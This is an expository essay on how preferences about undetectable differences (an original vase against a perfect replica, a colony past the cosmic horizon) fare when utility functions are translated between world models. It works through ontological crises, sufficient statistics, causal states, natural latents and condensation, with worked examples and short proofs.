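# Values that depend on differences an observer can never detect

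## World models, utility functions and predictive summaries

An undetectable distinction is a difference between two situations that does not change the probability of any future observation by a given observer. People care about such differences more often than the definition might suggest, and four examples cover most cases.

A collector owns a vase that a particular potter made. Someone offers to swap it for a replica so exact that no instrument, now or later, could tell the two apart, and the collector refuses.

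A group of colonists leaves for a distant supercluster of galaxies at nearly the speed of light. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, by the time they arrive they will be past the event horizon, the boundary beyond which no signal sent now can ever reach us. The people on Earth who paid for the ship still want the colony to flourish.

A daughter moves abroad and breaks off all contact for good. It is physically possible for her to send a letter, but she never will. Her father still hopes that she is happy.

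A woman who died centuries ago may or may not have forgiven her brother as she was dying, and no trace remains of whether she did. A trace is any present feature of the world that depends on a past fact and could serve as evidence of it. A descendant who reads about the quarrel may still hope that she forgave him.

All four preferences are easy to state in ordinary language. They are harder to restate in a description of the world built for prediction, because such a description need not include differences that don't help predict anything.

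### World models and latent variables

A world model, or ontology, is the set of states and variables an agent uses to describe the world and predict what it will observe. An agent is anything that acts to achieve a goal, such as a person, an animal or a machine. A utility function assigns each possible state or history of the world a number for how good it is. For instance, the collector's utility function assigns a higher number to states with the original on the shelf than to states with the replica there.

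This definition does not require the agent ever to find out the number. An agent that maximizes expected utility weights the utility of each possible state by its probability and picks the action with the highest average. It can do this even if it never learns which state it was in.

Much of what people value depends on latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly but that help explain the observations. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, use the standard example of a die with an unknown bias, where people see the rolls but not the bias. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay whose subtitle describes human values as a function of latent variables, gives an example in which an AI shows a person pictures of two possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place outside the pictures. The person ranks the worlds about equally,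 even though they would prefer the one without the genocide. More pictures would correct that ranking, but they would not help in the case of the vase.

### When the world model changes

When an agent revises its world model, a utility function stated in the old model's terms may no longer apply to anything. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. In his example, an artificial agent starts out with classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region of space at a given temperature. Its utility depends on temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If a quantum model then replaces the classical one, atoms are no longer fundamental, and the new model may not include them at all. The agent needs a rule for translating its utility function from the old model to the new one.

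One way to avoid the problem is to state the agent's goal only in terms of its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about what it does to its surroundings, and its inputs are only a proxy for that. Stating goals this way would also rule out all four preferences above, because the collector's inputs are the same with either vase.

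His own proposal is to construct a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one, and to give each new state the old utility of whatever it maps to. The old utility function U then becomes U∘φ. The map is probabilistic, so a new state can correspond to a mixture of old ones. An algorithm searches for φ and a companion map in the other direction that together bring the two models closest to simulating each other, both in the inputs they predict and in the effects of actions.

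De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and tried it on a small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to be at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end to the same end and split the new middle place about equally between the two old inner places. The translated utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, which is what most people would have wanted.

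The corridor example can also show how an undetectable distinction disappears. Extending de Blanc's example, suppose the old model records whether a mason or a machine laid the floor, that this affects no sensor reading or movement, and that the agent prefers a mason's floor. The old model now has eight states, with two possible floors for each of four places. The new model omits the floor's origin because it predicts nothing. De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels the states. Swapping "mason" and "machine" throughout the old model leaves its structure unchanged, so φ must map every new state half to the mason's floor and half to the machine's. A utility of 1 for the mason's floor and 0 for the machine's therefore becomes ½ everywhere, and the preference no longer influences anything the agent does.

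Keeping the floor's origin in the new model does not solve the problem either, because two maps between the old and new models then fit equally well. One matches mason with mason, and the other matches mason with machine. An agent that happened to use the second map would pursue the opposite of what it used to want.

### Sufficient statistics and quotients

Statisticians can say exactly when it is safe to discard information. A statistic is any function of the data. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 10* define a statistic as sufficient for an unknown parameter if the probabilities of the data, given the statistic's value, do not depend on the parameter.

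For example, suppose a coin has an unknown probability p of landing heads and is flipped three times. Each of the three sequences with exactly one head, such as heads, tails, tails, has probability p(1−p)², so together they have probability 3p(1−p)². Given that there was one head, each sequence therefore has probability 1/3, because p cancels. Someone who already knows the number of heads learns nothing more about the coin's bias from the order of the flips.

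| Number of heads | Sequences with that number | Probability of each, given the number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | TTT | 1 |
| 1 | HTT, THT, TTH | 1/3 |
| 2 | HHT, HTH, THH | 1/3 |
| 3 | HHH | 1 |

*Sufficiency* (Pati, 2016) makes the same point with a forged sequence of coin flips. Suppose a statistician loses the record of the flips and keeps only the number of ones. She can put that many ones into an urn, add a zero for each remaining flip, and draw them all out in random order. She can do this without knowing the coin's bias, and the forged sequence is just as useful for estimating that bias because it has the same probability distribution as the real one.

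The complete record is also a sufficient statistic, as is the number of heads together with the result of the first flip, but both keep more than the task needs. A minimal sufficient statistic can be computed from every other sufficient statistic, so nothing more can be discarded without losing information about the parameter. The number of heads is minimal, and so is three times the number of heads, which is why Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 11* distinguish the statistic from the grouping it produces. The many minimal sufficient statistics all sort the eight sequences into the same four classes.

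Mathematicians call the result of such a sorting a quotient. To form one, choose a relation that says when two items are equivalent for some purpose, and then treat all equivalent items as a single item. A twelve-hour clock is a familiar quotient: it merges three in the morning with three in the afternoon. Evans (2026), in *Theory of Statistical Inference*, constructs the minimal sufficient statistic directly in this way. He counts two sets of data as equivalent when their probabilities stand in the same ratio whatever the parameter is, and proves that the collection of equivalence classes is itself a minimal sufficient statistic. (The construction can fail for some models with continuous distributions, which Evans regards as irrelevant to the theory.)

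Whether the count of heads is an adequate summary of the flips depends on its purpose. Pati warns that the count is enough only if the model is right. If the flips may influence one another, or the bias may drift, the order contains evidence of this that the count does not. A person can also care about the order for reasons unrelated to evidence. For estimating the bias under the model, however, the count is enough, as the Rao–Blackwell theorem in Carnegie Mellon University's notes illustrates. Replacing any estimate of the bias with its average over all data sets that share the same value of a sufficient statistic never increases the expected squared error. For example, a crude estimate uses only the first flip, giving 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Averaged over all sequences with k heads in n flips, it becomes k/n, and its variance falls from p(1−p) to p(1−p)/n.

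Suppose a gambler wins one dollar if the first flip comes up heads. The same averaging turns his winnings into k/n dollars. That number is an excellent estimate of the bias but useless for telling whether he won, and it fails in the same way as the ½ that the corridor agent ended up with for its floor.

### The appeal of a predictive summary

The predictive quotient applies this construction to prediction in general. It groups all situations that give the same predictions for an observer's future observations. One well-studied version sorts past histories into classes called causal states. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999) showed that no smaller representation predicts as accurately as they do.

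Such a summary appeals to anyone who wants to translate values because two models can agree on every testable prediction and still have entirely different internal structures, a problem the philosopher W. V. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell start from this indeterminacy when they ask under what conditions one agent's concepts must be expressible in another's. If one agent thinks in terms of atoms and the other in terms of wave functions, comparing their vocabularies item by item may not yield a translation.

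The predictive quotient depends only on which situations lead to which predictions, so two agents who predict alike can each compute it privately and arrive at the same classes, whatever names they use for them. They can then easily match their classes, because any two classes differ in at least one prediction; otherwise the quotient would have merged them. The ambiguity between mason and machine therefore cannot arise, and one agent can pass the other a utility function that gives a number to each class without loss. This assumes that the agents agree on what counts as an observation and on how probable each observation is, which is a strong assumption for a human and a machine with different senses. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar assumption for natural latents, the variables they prove to be translatable.

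A utility function on the original states can carry over to the quotient unchanged only if it assigns the same value to any two states that the quotient merges. The collector's utility function can't, because it assigns different values to the original and the replica, which the quotient merges into one class.

### Real, important, translatable

Whether an undetectable difference is real, whether it can matter, and whether a given translation can preserve it are three separate questions. Concluding from the above that the collector is confused conflates them.

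Whether a difference is real depends on what the world contains, and this is more open to doubt in some of the four cases than in others. The daughter can observe her own happiness, so the difference is undetectable only for her father. For the ship, *The Fabric of Real Things* describes a view on which a statement must be about things connected to the speaker by causal links, which may run backwards in time. Someone who saw the shipyard can therefore refer to the ship built there, even after it has crossed the horizon. The same reasoning seems to work for the vase, because a chain of causes leads back from it to the potter's hands. The reasoning fits the dying woman's case less well, because no remaining evidence favours one answer over the other.

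Whether a difference can matter is a question about value and choice. A person may accept that only one of the two vases came from the potter and still hold that nobody has a reason to care which. The cases also differ in what someone who cares could do. The people paying for the ship can affect how the colonists fare if they act before the launch, but no one can now change whether the woman forgave her brother.

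Whether a translation between two models can preserve a difference is a mathematical question about the models and the map between them. The answer doesn't settle whether the difference is real or whether anyone has reason to care about it. If a gambler bets on the first of several coin flips, that flip really does come up heads or tails, and the gambler has money on it, but the total count of heads doesn't record how it landed. A translation can also preserve a distinction that corresponds to nothing real. If both models have a variable for whether a house is haunted, a preference for houses without ghosts will translate intact. Concluding that a collector has no reason to prefer one of two vases because a summary treats them as the same requires a further premise, such as that a sensible goal must be one whose success somebody could test.

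## Causal states and the distinctions they merge

Causal states give the predictive quotient an exact form. Consider an observer who records one symbol at each step, such as 0 or 1. The record so far is a history, h, and whatever comes after it is a future. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent when

P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

for every possible future of every length. A causal state is a complete class of equivalent histories. Shalizi and Crutchfield describe how to reach these classes in stages. First group together the histories that give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Then split any group whose members disagree about the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. The causal states are the groups left when no length of future produces another split.

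If a coin has a known bias, every history of flips gives the same forecast, so there is only one causal state. This holds even though the observer could tell one sequence from another while watching the flips. A source that alternates between 0 and 1 has two causal states, one for each symbol it might have just emitted.

A causal state can also depend on events from long ago. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, describe a source in which 1s always come in unbroken runs of even length. To predict the next symbol, an observer must know whether the length of the current run so far is odd or even. The observer can't always work this out from a fixed number of recent symbols, because the run may have started earlier. Two causal states are still enough, one for odd lengths and one for even.

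The name "causal state" is misleading, because the construction describes which futures tend to follow which pasts, not what would happen if someone intervened. In *Prediction Processes; Markovian (and Conceivably Causal) Representations of Stochastic Processes* (2016), Shalizi explains that the physicists Crutchfield and Young introduced the term in 1989, and that physicists use the word "causal" more casually than statisticians do. The potter's work is among the causes of the vase, but it affects an observer's causal state only if it changes a forecast.

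### Why no smaller summary predicts as well

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that causal states predict as well as the complete history, that no equally accurate summary is smaller, and that any summary equally accurate and equally small sorts histories into the same classes. They measure both accuracy and size using entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is one bit for a fair coin flip and zero for a certain outcome. The size of a summary is the entropy of its classes, which is roughly the memory needed to record which class the history is in.

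Another source from Barnett and Crutchfield emits 0s and 1s. After a 0, the next symbol is always 1, and after a 1, both symbols are equally likely. In the long run, two-thirds of the symbols are 1s. The source's two causal states correspond to whether the last symbol was 0 or 1. The table compares them with a coarser summary and a finer one.

| What the observer remembers | Uncertainty about the next symbol | Size of the summary |
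|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 bits | 0 bits |
| The last symbol (the causal states) | 0.67 bits | 0.92 bits |
| The last two symbols | 0.67 bits | 1.58 bits |

Remembering nothing makes the forecasts worse, and remembering two symbols takes more memory without improving them.

No summary of the history can predict the future more accurately than the causal state. An observer computes any summary from the history, so no summary can contain more information about the future than the history does. A causal state gives the same probabilities for the future as each history in it, so it loses none of that information.

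The causal states are a minimal sufficient statistic for the future, which means that no summary of the past can predict as well with less information. If another summary groups together histories from two different causal states, its forecast for that group is a blend of two different forecasts, and a blend is more uncertain than the forecasts in it are on average. In the table, blending the two causal states raises the uncertainty from 0.67 to 0.92 bits. A summary that predicts as well as the causal states must therefore keep each of its groups inside a single causal state. Knowing the group is then enough to work out the causal state, so the summary contains at least as much information as the causal states do.

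The same argument shows that the causal states are unique. If the rival summary is also no larger than the causal states, then a history's causal state must determine its group in the rival summary too, so the two summaries sort histories in the same way. The only exceptions are histories with probability zero, because sorting them differently doesn't affect any forecast.

These proofs assume that time and observations are discrete, that the source's statistics do not change over time, and that the exact probabilities are known. *Prediction Processes* credits the probabilist Frank Knight with a more general version from 1975 that covers continuous time and changing statistics.

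Two equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same symbols follow both. Suppose the observer sees the symbol a after equivalent histories h and h′. Each future that begins with a had the same probability after h as after h′, and so did a itself. Dividing the probability of each such future by the probability of a gives the same forecast for everything after a, so the extended histories are also equivalent. An observer can therefore keep only the current causal state, updating it as new symbols arrive, without losing any detail that would help with later prediction.

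### Observers who act

So far the observer only watches, but people can also open boxes, send letters and run tests. Barnett and Crutchfield extend the definition to cover this. The history now contains both actions and observations, and two histories are equivalent when

P(future observations | h, future actions) = P(future observations | h′, future actions)

for every sequence of future actions and observations. They prove again that the resulting classes predict as well as the full history, are minimal and are unique.

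The phrase "every sequence of future actions" includes actions the observer will never take. For example, a device with two buttons, 0 and 1, might display a 1 if the current and previous presses were both 0, and a 0 otherwise. (Barnett and Crutchfield use the same rule for one of their examples.) Someone who always presses 1 will see only 0s, whatever the previous press was. But pressing 0 next would show whether the previous press was 0 or 1, so the two histories belong to different causal states even if the person never presses 0. The summary drops a difference only if no course of action would give any evidence of it.

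Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, use this construction to design simulated worlds for testing AI agents. The title refers to the thought experiment about a brain in a vat, which cannot tell that its inputs come from a computer. They note that the same classes are also known as predictive state representations and as the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy's instrumental states. They also prove that these classes form the smallest model whose states contain only information from the past. Some models are smaller because they allow negative "probabilities", but nobody can simulate the states of such a model step by step.

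### Which utility functions fit

The function ε maps each history h to the causal state ε(h) that contains it, and a utility function U gives each history a number. Writing U on causal states means finding a function V that gives each causal state a number, with U(h) = V(ε(h)) for every history h. Such a V exists if and only if U gives the same number to all histories in the same causal state.

If V exists and two histories h and h′ are in the same causal state, then ε(h) = ε(h′), so U(h) = V(ε(h)) = V(ε(h′)) = U(h′). Conversely, if U is constant within each causal state, we can let V assign each state the single value that U takes on its histories. V is then well defined, and V(ε(h)) = U(h) for every history h.

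Economists treat two utility functions as the same if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, since both lead to the same choices. If U assigns different values to two histories in the same class, no such rescaling removes the difference.

The criterion is strict for the coin with a known bias. All histories are in one causal state, so a utility function on past flips meets the criterion only if it assigns every history the same value. The gambler's utility function depends on the result of the first flip, so it fails the criterion even if the gambler saw the coin land.

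If someone cares only about what they will observe from now on, causal states keep every distinction they need to evaluate a plan. The plan's expected utility depends only on the probabilities of those observations given the plan. Equivalent histories give the same probabilities, so they give each plan the same expected utility. *Prediction Processes* cites a more general theorem, due to Blackwell and Girshick, that under any loss function the best strategy needs only a sufficient statistic. The theorem applies to forecasting because the loss compares a prediction with what later happens. It does not guarantee that the statistic is enough when the loss depends on a fact that the statistic leaves out and that no later observation will reveal.

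### A vase in a museum

Suppose a museum owns three original vases and one perfect replica. It picked one of the four at random to display, and nobody recorded which. A visitor can see whether the vase is intact or broken, but nothing the visitor does will ever give evidence of its provenance (who made it, who owned it and what happened to it). Originals and replicas are equally likely to break.

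The visitor values both the condition of the vase and its provenance:

| | Original | Replica |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10 | 4 |
| Broken | 1 | 0 |

Provenance is not in the visitor's record of observations, so the example has to group full situations, including the parts the visitor never sees. As before, two situations are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for all the visitor's future observations, whatever the visitor does. The constancy criterion still holds, because its proof did not depend on what the classes contain.

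The four situations fall into two classes, intact and broken. An intact original and an intact replica give the same forecasts because they look alike and break at the same rate. A broken original and a broken replica also give the same forecasts. Intact and broken are separate classes because the visitor can see the difference.

The utility function takes the values 10 and 4 on the intact class, and 1 and 0 on the broken class. Because it varies within each class, it cannot be defined on the summary, which records only condition.

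The visitor could instead give each class its average. The chance that the vase is an original is 0.75, so the averages are:

- Intact: 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5
- Broken: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75

These averages still favour protecting the vase from damage, but they give no reason to object to swapping the original for the replica, because the vase is in the intact class before and after the swap.

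The problem depends on both the classes and the utility function. A visitor who valued any intact vase at 10 and any broken one at 1 could use the same two-class summary without losing any information relevant to their utility.

Making the four numbers part of what the visitor observes might be one way to keep them. Rosas and colleagues allow an agent's observations to include a reward signal, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. If the visitor received a signal of 10, 4, 1 or 0, all four situations would give different forecasts. The utility function would then fit, but only because the visitor could tell from the signal whether the vase was original.

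### Erased from the summary, but still in the full model

The two-class summary omits provenance, but grouping the four situations into two classes does not change the full model, which still contains all four.

*Prediction Processes* makes a similar point about physical systems. Suppose a system has a detailed microscopic state, and an observer sees only a coarse measurement of it. Grouping histories of the measurement into causal states also sorts the microscopic states into cells. Only moving the system from one cell to another changes the probabilities of future measurements, but Shalizi notes that a change inside a cell might still make a difference "to something else". He treats the cells as a lower bound on how much structure the system has. Swapping the museum's original for its replica is a change inside a cell, but it changes whether the potter's vase is on display.

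The claims in some writing on causal states seem stronger. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) locates the architecture of a complex system in its causal states. Shalizi and Crutchfield argue that Occam's razor, the principle that it is pointless to do with more what one can do with less, "all but forces us to use" causal states. A defender of the two-class summary could make the same argument about the museum. Anyone can add details to a model without changing its forecasts, so the defender could ask why this one should be kept.

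The problem with this reply is that Occam's razor compares ways of doing the same task. Shalizi and Crutchfield explicitly fix that task as accurate prediction before they apply the razor. Working out how good a situation is by the visitor's standards is a different task, and the two-class summary cannot do it. Shalizi and Crutchfield also remark that it is easy to invent tasks for which the best rule does not use causal states at all.

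There is also a factual basis for including provenance in the museum model. The museum bought three vases from the potter and one from a copyist, then drew lots to choose which to display. A person who knows this has ordinary reasons to think that the vase on display is either an original or a copy, and to put the chance of an original at 0.75, but has no further evidence about which it is. Someone who invented a third kind of vase with no such history would have a much weaker case for including it in the model.

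Engineers also keep details that forecasting doesn't need. Rosas and colleagues recommend the minimal predictive model for studying what an agent could learn from its surroundings. For tracing how an agent's behaviour led to a bad outcome, they recommend models that can run backwards in time, which not every model can. The complete history of actions and observations also counts as a world model by their definition, although it is extremely wasteful. All these models can produce the same experience for the agent, and the choice depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

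### A single late observation

Equivalence covers futures of every length, so two situations are not equivalent if even one future observation, however distant, is more likely in one than in the other. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that two histories belong to different causal states if they give the same forecasts for the next L steps but different forecasts after that.

Suppose someone did record the result of the museum's draw, in a sealed letter that is the only evidence of it. With probability 0.001, the museum will open the letter in forty years and read it to the visitor. Otherwise nobody will ever open it. The probability that the visitor hears the word "original" that day is therefore 0.001 if the vase is an original and 0 if it is the replica. This small difference splits the two classes into four today. Each class contains a single situation, so the utility function is constant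 on every class, and the values 10, 4, 1 and 0 carry over.

The visitor still doesn't know which vase is on display, and the expected utility of an intact vase is still 8.5. But the summary now has separate entries for the original and the replica, so it can record a swap. If the visitor learned that the museum was about to put the replica on display, the expected utility would fall to 4.

The split may not last. If the letter burns unread and the visitor learns of the fire, the probability of hearing "original" becomes zero in both cases. The two cases then merge again, and nothing the visitor observes afterward can distinguish them.

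It is much easier to show that two situations differ than that they are equivalent. One reliable difference in the observations is enough to show that they differ, but equivalence requires equal probabilities for every future of every length, which no finite amount of data can establish. A claim that a distinction is undetectable therefore depends on a model of the world, such as the assumption that no instrument will ever distinguish a replica from an original.

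Practical summaries also tend to merge more than the definition permits. If someone needs forecasts for only the next thirty years, a summary that ignores the letter is just as accurate and takes less memory. *Prediction Processes* describes the information bottleneck, a method that gives up some predictive information to save memory. It could easily discard a one-in-a-thousand chance of hearing a single word. In both cases the visitor would lose the distinction between original and replica even though it was detectable.

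## Natural latents and facts recorded in several places

The sealed letter was the only record of which vase the museum had drawn. Most facts people talk about have left several records. Wentworth and Lorell proved that a fact recorded in more than one place is especially easy to translate from one world model to another.

Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each learn a model of the same environment. The agents agree on the probabilities of certain observables, X, but Alice explains them with a latent variable Λᴬ and Bob with a latent variable Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can guarantee that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, so that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable can work out the value of hers. Alice doesn't know how Bob thinks, so the guarantee has to hold for every latent variable he could use to explain the observables.

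### Mediation and redundancy

The observables come in at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, such as the first 500 rolls of a die and the next 500. A latent variable Λ mediates between the parts if they are independent once Λ is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The bias of the die is a mediator because someone who knows it can't predict the remaining rolls any better by also seeing the first 500.

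A latent variable is redundant if each part is enough to determine it, which means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a bicycle photograph cut into small patches. If each patch alone is enough to work out the bicycle's colour, the colour is redundant over the patches.

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. It is redundant because measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and it is a mediator because, once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about a distant one.

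Either condition is easy to meet alone. X₁ itself is a mediator, because someone who knows all of X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂, but it usually contains many details that X₂ lacks. A constant is redundant, because it can be recovered from either variable, but it explains none of the dependence between them.

### Why a redundant fact translates

Any mediator determines any redundant latent. Let Λ be a mediator and Λ′ a redundant latent, and fix Λ at one of its values. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Λ′, so they always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. Each value of Λ therefore fixes a single value of Λ′, which makes Λ′ a function of Λ.

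If Bob's latent is a mediator and Alice's is redundant, hers is therefore a function of his, whatever else his contains.

Alice can get the guarantee only if her latent is natural. X₁ is a mediator, so Bob might use it as his latent. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might use, it must be a function of X₁. By the same reasoning, it must be a function of X₂, so it is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell already assume that Alice's latent is a mediator, and a latent that is both redundant and a mediator is natural.

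Redundancy alone makes the translation work. The assumption that Alice's latent is a mediator ensures that she has something worth translating. In the online discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, a reader noted that without this assumption her latent could be a constant, which is trivially a function of any variable.

If Bob's latent is also natural, the two latents are functions of each other, so they differ only in how the agents label the values.

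### Two records of one vase

The museum again owns three original vases and one replica, and has put one of the four on display at random. This time an archive entry, X₁, and a certificate, X₂, each correctly record whether the vase on display is an original. Everything else about the two documents, such as the ink and the handwriting, is independent.

Alice's latent is the provenance bit, which has two values, "original" and "replica". The chance of an original is 0.75, so the entropy of the bit is

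−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.811 bits

The bit is a natural latent. It is redundant, because either document reveals it, and it is a mediator, because the documents have nothing else in common.

Suppose Bob has no concept of an original. He thinks of the four vases by their inventory numbers, 1 to 4, and number 4 is the replica. His latent is the number of the vase on display. Once he knows the number, the two documents are independent, so his latent is a mediator too. Alice's bit must therefore be a function of his number. The function maps 1, 2 and 3 to "original" and 4 to "replica".

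Alice can now give Bob her preferences. If she values an intact original at 10 and an intact replica at 4, Bob assigns a value of 10 to an intact vase numbered 1, 2 or 3, and a value of 4 to an intact vase numbered 4. De Blanc's method could not tell a mason's floor from a machine's, but here the documents rule out the wrong match, because in both agents' models number 4 goes with documents that contain the word "replica".

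The theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but Alice and Bob still have to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it would be hard for agents to figure out which words refer to which natural latents.

The example also depends on the records being correct. If both clerks had copied their entries from a dealer who sometimes lied, the natural latent would be the dealer's claim, because that is what the two documents have in common. Alice could be sure of translating a preference about the claim, but not her preference for a real original.

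### Measuring the error in bits

Real records are rarely perfect, so Wentworth and Lorell also proved an approximate version. The redundancy error, ε_red, is a limit on how much uncertainty about the redundant latent Λ′ remains after seeing either part of the observables. The mediation error, ε_med, is a limit on how much information X₁ and X₂ still share once the mediator Λ is known. The theorem then becomes

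H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where H(Λ′ | Λ) is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains once Λ is known.

In the worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias is unknown, and every value is equally likely beforehand. The two results almost always match unless the coin is very close to fair, so the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The flips are independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The bias therefore determines the first result to within about 0.12 bits.

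The factor of 2 appears because the proof uses redundancy once for each part of the observables. If the two parts have different errors, the sum of those errors can replace 2ε_red. In Carol's case, the first batch determines its own result exactly, so the limit falls to 0.058 bits.

The table applies this sharper limit to the vase. In the second row, the archive clerk writes down the wrong answer one time in a hundred. In the last two rows, fire has destroyed one or both documents and left nothing legible.

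| Records | Uncertainty given the archive entry | Uncertainty given the certificate | Most that Bob's latent can leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Archive entry wrong 1% of the time | 0.073 bits | 0 bits | 0.073 bits |
| Archive entry destroyed | 0.811 bits | 0 bits | 0.811 bits |
| Both destroyed | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits | 0.811 bits |

A small clerical error weakens the guarantee only slightly, but losing the archive entry removes it completely. The limit is then 0.811 bits, the entire initial uncertainty. The ashes and the certificate are independent, so Bob needs no latent variable to explain a connection between them. He can use a constant, which carries no information about the vase's provenance.

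When both documents are gone, no observable carries the bit at all.

### When there is no guarantee

Even without a guarantee, Alice's concept can still be meaningful, and she and Bob may still be able to translate it. If only the certificate survives, she can define an original as a vase whose certificate contains the word "original". Bob can read the certificate too, so he will understand exactly what she means.

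A translation can exist even after both documents burn. Bob may still think in terms of inventory numbers, and number 4 is still the replica. If he and Alice both remember how the museum acquired the vases, she can tell him which number to avoid. But Bob no longer needs the numbers to model the remaining observables, and Alice cannot use those observables to work out the replica's number if she has forgotten it.

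Researchers have also found translations without first proving that one must exist. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings from one model to another without examples of the same text in both. Text embeddings are the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text. *Nature vs. Nurture*, however, found limits to how well image models' embeddings translate into one another.

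### What the theorem requires

Some observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ share some quantity that each determines with certainty, and are independent once that quantity is known. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are single flips of a coin of unknown bias. Heads on one flip makes heads on the other more likely, but neither flip determines anything about the other with certainty. The only redundant latent is therefore a constant, which is not a mediator because the flips are not independent. The bias is still a sensible variable for both agents to use. If X₁ and X₂ each contain hundreds of flips, they give nearly the same estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent.

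The agents must also agree on how to divide the observables. Suppose Alice and Bob count both documents as X₁ and the vase's appearance as X₂. The original and the replica look the same, so X₂ no longer determines the provenance bit. The bit is therefore no longer redundant, even though only the grouping of the observables has changed.

They also need to give the observables the same probabilities. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that small errors in mediation and redundancy do limited damage, but small disagreements about the observables can sometimes break the result. They say a version based on algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs, avoids this problem. Another reader in the discussion raised the more basic difficulty that people often care about things that ordinary sensors fall far short of determining.

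### Comparison with causal states

The theorem also relates natural latents to causal states. Let X₁ be an observer's history and X₂ the future. The causal state is a mediator between them, because once it is known, the rest of the history doesn't change any forecast. It therefore determines everything that can be learned from the history alone and also from the future alone. Any natural latent between past and future is a function of the causal state, so it cannot preserve a distinction that the causal state loses.

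Causal states often preserve more. For the source that alternates between 0 and 1, the causal state is the last symbol. An observer who saw only the future could work it out, so this causal state is a natural latent. For the source that always emits a 1 after a 0, and after a 1 emits either symbol with equal probability, the causal state is again the last symbol, but if the next symbol is 1, the last one could have been either 0 or 1. On average the future leaves 0.67 bits of uncertainty about the last symbol, so this causal state is not a natural latent.

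Wentworth and Lorell describe processes in which one feature stays almost fixed for a long time while everything else is thoroughly scrambled. That feature is then approximately a natural latent between the initial state and a much later one.

In the vase example, the two summaries differ when only one record survives. Suppose a visitor has read neither document but might read any that survive.

| Surviving records | Does the visitor's predictive quotient keep provenance? | Is provenance a natural latent over the two documents? |
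|---|---|---|
| Archive entry and certificate | Yes | Yes |
| Certificate only | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | No |

One record that the visitor might read is enough for the predictive quotient, as it was with the sealed letter. A natural latent needs a second record. (Physicists also use redundant records, to explain why different observers of a quantum system agree about it.)

Causal states always exist, because any set of histories can be sorted by the forecasts they support. Natural latents may not exist, but to use them, Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂, not about everything they will ever observe.

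### Condensation and facts in a single record

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) also covers facts recorded in only one place. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Clerks keep notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook labelled with any of them. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks.

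Suppose the certificate also records which of two kilns fired the vase, but the archive entry does not. Both kilns are equally likely whether the vase is an original or the replica. If the clerks keep a separate copy of each document, they must fetch 0.811 + 1.811 = 2.62 bits to answer a question about both, because they fetch the provenance bit twice. If they instead file provenance once, under both documents, and the kiln under the certificate alone, they need only 1.81 bits, which is the joint entropy of the documents. Eisenstat calls an arrangement perfect if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

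The kiln has a place in this arrangement, though it is not part of the natural latent. Gillen and Chiang (2026) showed in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* that anyone who has a natural latent can build a condensation from it, and that the agreement between natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

That theorem gives a weaker guarantee for facts filed under a single document. If two agents both have perfect condensations, each of one agent's latents is a function of the other's latents with the same or broader labels. For example, Bob might file under the certificate whether the vase fits one of two descriptions, an original from the first kiln or a replica from the second. He can work out the kiln from this only if he also knows the provenance. The two facts together give the contents of the certificate, which he and Alice could both read anyway.

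There is little evidence yet about how widely the theory applies. Demski notes that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. In *Research Directions in Condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) proposes a looser standard and illustrates it with observations that each depend on rolls of several biased dice, but asks for less artificial examples. In *Elementary Condensation*, Kirchner (2026) used the scoring rule to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models. The rankings were mostly sensible, but Kirchner did not test whether two arrangements with good scores contain the same concepts.

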